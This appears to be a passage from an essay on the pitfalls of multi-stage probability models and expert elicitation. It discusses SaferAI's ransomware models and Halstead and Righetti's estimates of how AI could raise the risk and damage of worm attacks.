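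Yudkowsky advises against this style of reasoning altogether. Jeff Kaufman, whose estimate of the chance that cryonics will work was among those Yudkowsky criticized, describes the fallacy more narrowly in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), as a way to get predictive modelling wrong. Other critics point out that the multiplication rule is true, so any error must come from the numbers or the list of stages. Both can be improved, which is a good reason to keep the method and check its inputs. Avoiding multiplication would not help a forecaster, because she would still have to judge the same chain of events in her head.

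A long list of ways to attack can mislead as much as a long list of obstacles, but by making the overall estimate too high. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage fallacy* describes this error. If ten independent routes each have a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one works is about 10%. An expert who finds 1% uncomfortably low and says 5% for each would get about 40%.

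SaferAI's models avoid some of these faults because Murray and colleagues leave out steps that an attacker could skip and steps whose failures an earlier step already covers. But the models are still sensitive to cautious answers. In the ransomware model, an attacker without AI has about a 10% chance of succeeding at all 11 tactics. If the tactics were equally hard, the chance of success at each would be 81%. If experts then estimated every tactic five percentage points too low, the combined estimate would be 5%, half the correct figure.

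Downes and Hobbs go further and argue that numerical estimates of nuclear terrorism are misleading, because there is no meaningful way to put a number on the risk. They would use models to find out where experts disagree, and they want more research on how terrorists make decisions and adapt to security measures. Their objection is strong against quoting a total such as 29%, but weaker against estimates of uplift. If AI doubles the chance of success at one necessary step and changes nothing else, it doubles the chance for the whole attack, whether it was one in ten or one in a million.

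### Asking experts about the whole attack

One critic in the online discussion of SaferAI's models guessed that cybersecurity experts would give better answers if SaferAI described an AI system to them and asked directly for the yearly damage, instead of asking about each step. The critic mainly worried that the models leave out factors that could change the result enormously. For example, successful attacks attract more attackers, and heavy losses make companies spend more on defence. The easiest targets may already have been hit, governments might step in, and AI may make new kinds of attack possible.

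Such effects can be as large as the uplift. If AI doubles an attack's chance of success and the higher profits attract 50% more attempts, the number of successful attacks triples. If defenders then halve the success rate, the number is only 50% higher than it was without AI. SaferAI's experts can allow for some of these effects when they estimate the number of criminal groups, but Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their models do not connect that number to the probability of success.

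SaferAI's team replied that experts find narrow questions easier, and cited a textbook on elicitation that lists three studies from 1988 to 1996 in which splitting a question improved the answers. They admitted that combining the narrow answers might undo this improvement. They also doubted that a direct question would capture the missing effects any better, since each expert would have to model those effects mentally and might imagine a different scenario from the others. Statistical methods can connect the factors, but experts would then have to estimate how strong each connection is.

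The critic accepted that explicit models make reasoning easier to check. SaferAI has a little evidence for this. Murray and colleagues replaced three of a model's twelve probabilities, and the reasons for them, with false ones before sending it to an expert reviewer, who objected to all three. This was only one reviewer, but the same test could not be run at all on a single figure for total damage.

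Halstead and Righetti used both approaches in their study of worms. Their risk model has only three parts for each tier of attacker: capability, willingness and damage. They kept it small because extra parameters are often correlated, which amplifies errors, and because forecasting research suggests that simple models usually match or beat complex ones when data are sparse. They combined the tiers' chances of an attack with the OR rule, since adding them would double-count years in which more than one tier attacks.

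The model covers only the first major worm attack of the year. A first attack could make companies improve their security or inspire imitators, and Halstead and Righetti had no good way to model either effect. Covering only the first attack avoids part of the critic's objection but leaves out all later attacks.

They also asked respondents directly for the chance that a worm attack would cause at least $10 billion in damage in 2026, and for the total damage from all such worms that year. The table gives the median answers, with and without the imagined AI advance that lets a quarter of moderately skilled hackers develop elite exploits.

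| Direct estimate for 2026 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a $10 billion attack, no further AI progress | About 12% | About 5% |
| Chance of a $10 billion attack, with the AI advance | 41% | 15% |
| Expected total damage, no further AI progress | $15 billion | $10 billion |
| Expected total damage, with the AI advance | $67 billion | $33 billion |

Without the AI advance, the experts' estimates of the chance of a large attack imply expected damage of about $2.4 billion a year from the first such attack, and the superforecasters' estimates imply about $1 billion. Both figures are close to the historical record, in which two worms since 2009 caused very roughly $1 billion of damage a year. The direct estimates of total damage are about ten times higher than that. Halstead and Righetti find them implausible because the largest worm attacks should account for most of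 the damage, and smaller ones could hardly make up the difference.

The format of the question may explain much of the excess. Respondents gave a probability for each range of damage, and the median superforecaster gave 0.1% to damage between $1 trillion and $10 trillion. That answer alone adds between $1 billion and $10 billion to the expected yearly damage. Hardly anyone can tell a 0.1% chance from a 0.01% chance, but the total depends heavily on which one they give. Respondents could correct the calculated total if it did not match their beliefs, but the median stayed high.

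The answers to the two direct questions agree much better on uplift than on the level of risk. In the experts' answers, the AI advance multiplied the chance of a large attack by about 3.5 and total damage by about 4.5. In the superforecasters' answers, it multiplied them by about 3 and 3.3. This agreement is encouraging, but it does not show that the ratios are right, because both sets of answers come from a small group of people who had read the same summary of the evidence.

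The model also showed disagreement that the direct estimates could not. The authors, experts and superforecasters usually agreed on total damage to within a factor of ten, but they disagreed substantially about which tiers of attacker would cause it. A company needs that information to decide whether to guard against lone hackers or against states.

SaferAI's team would like to collect both kinds of estimate and use the direct one to find unrealistic parts of the model, but has so far lacked the experts' time and the money to pay for it. It could start by asking each expert one extra question, which would add little time or expense. The elicitor should ask it before the questions about steps, so that the expert doesn't just multiply her own answers. If she first says that 30 of 100 amateurs would finish a telescope, and her later answers about the steps multiply to 12 of 100, the elicitor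 can show her both numbers and ask which step she would change. She may realise that she judged the last steps as if a beginner were attempting them, when only people who had already made a good mirror would get that far. Or she may decide that 30 was too high because she had forgotten a step.
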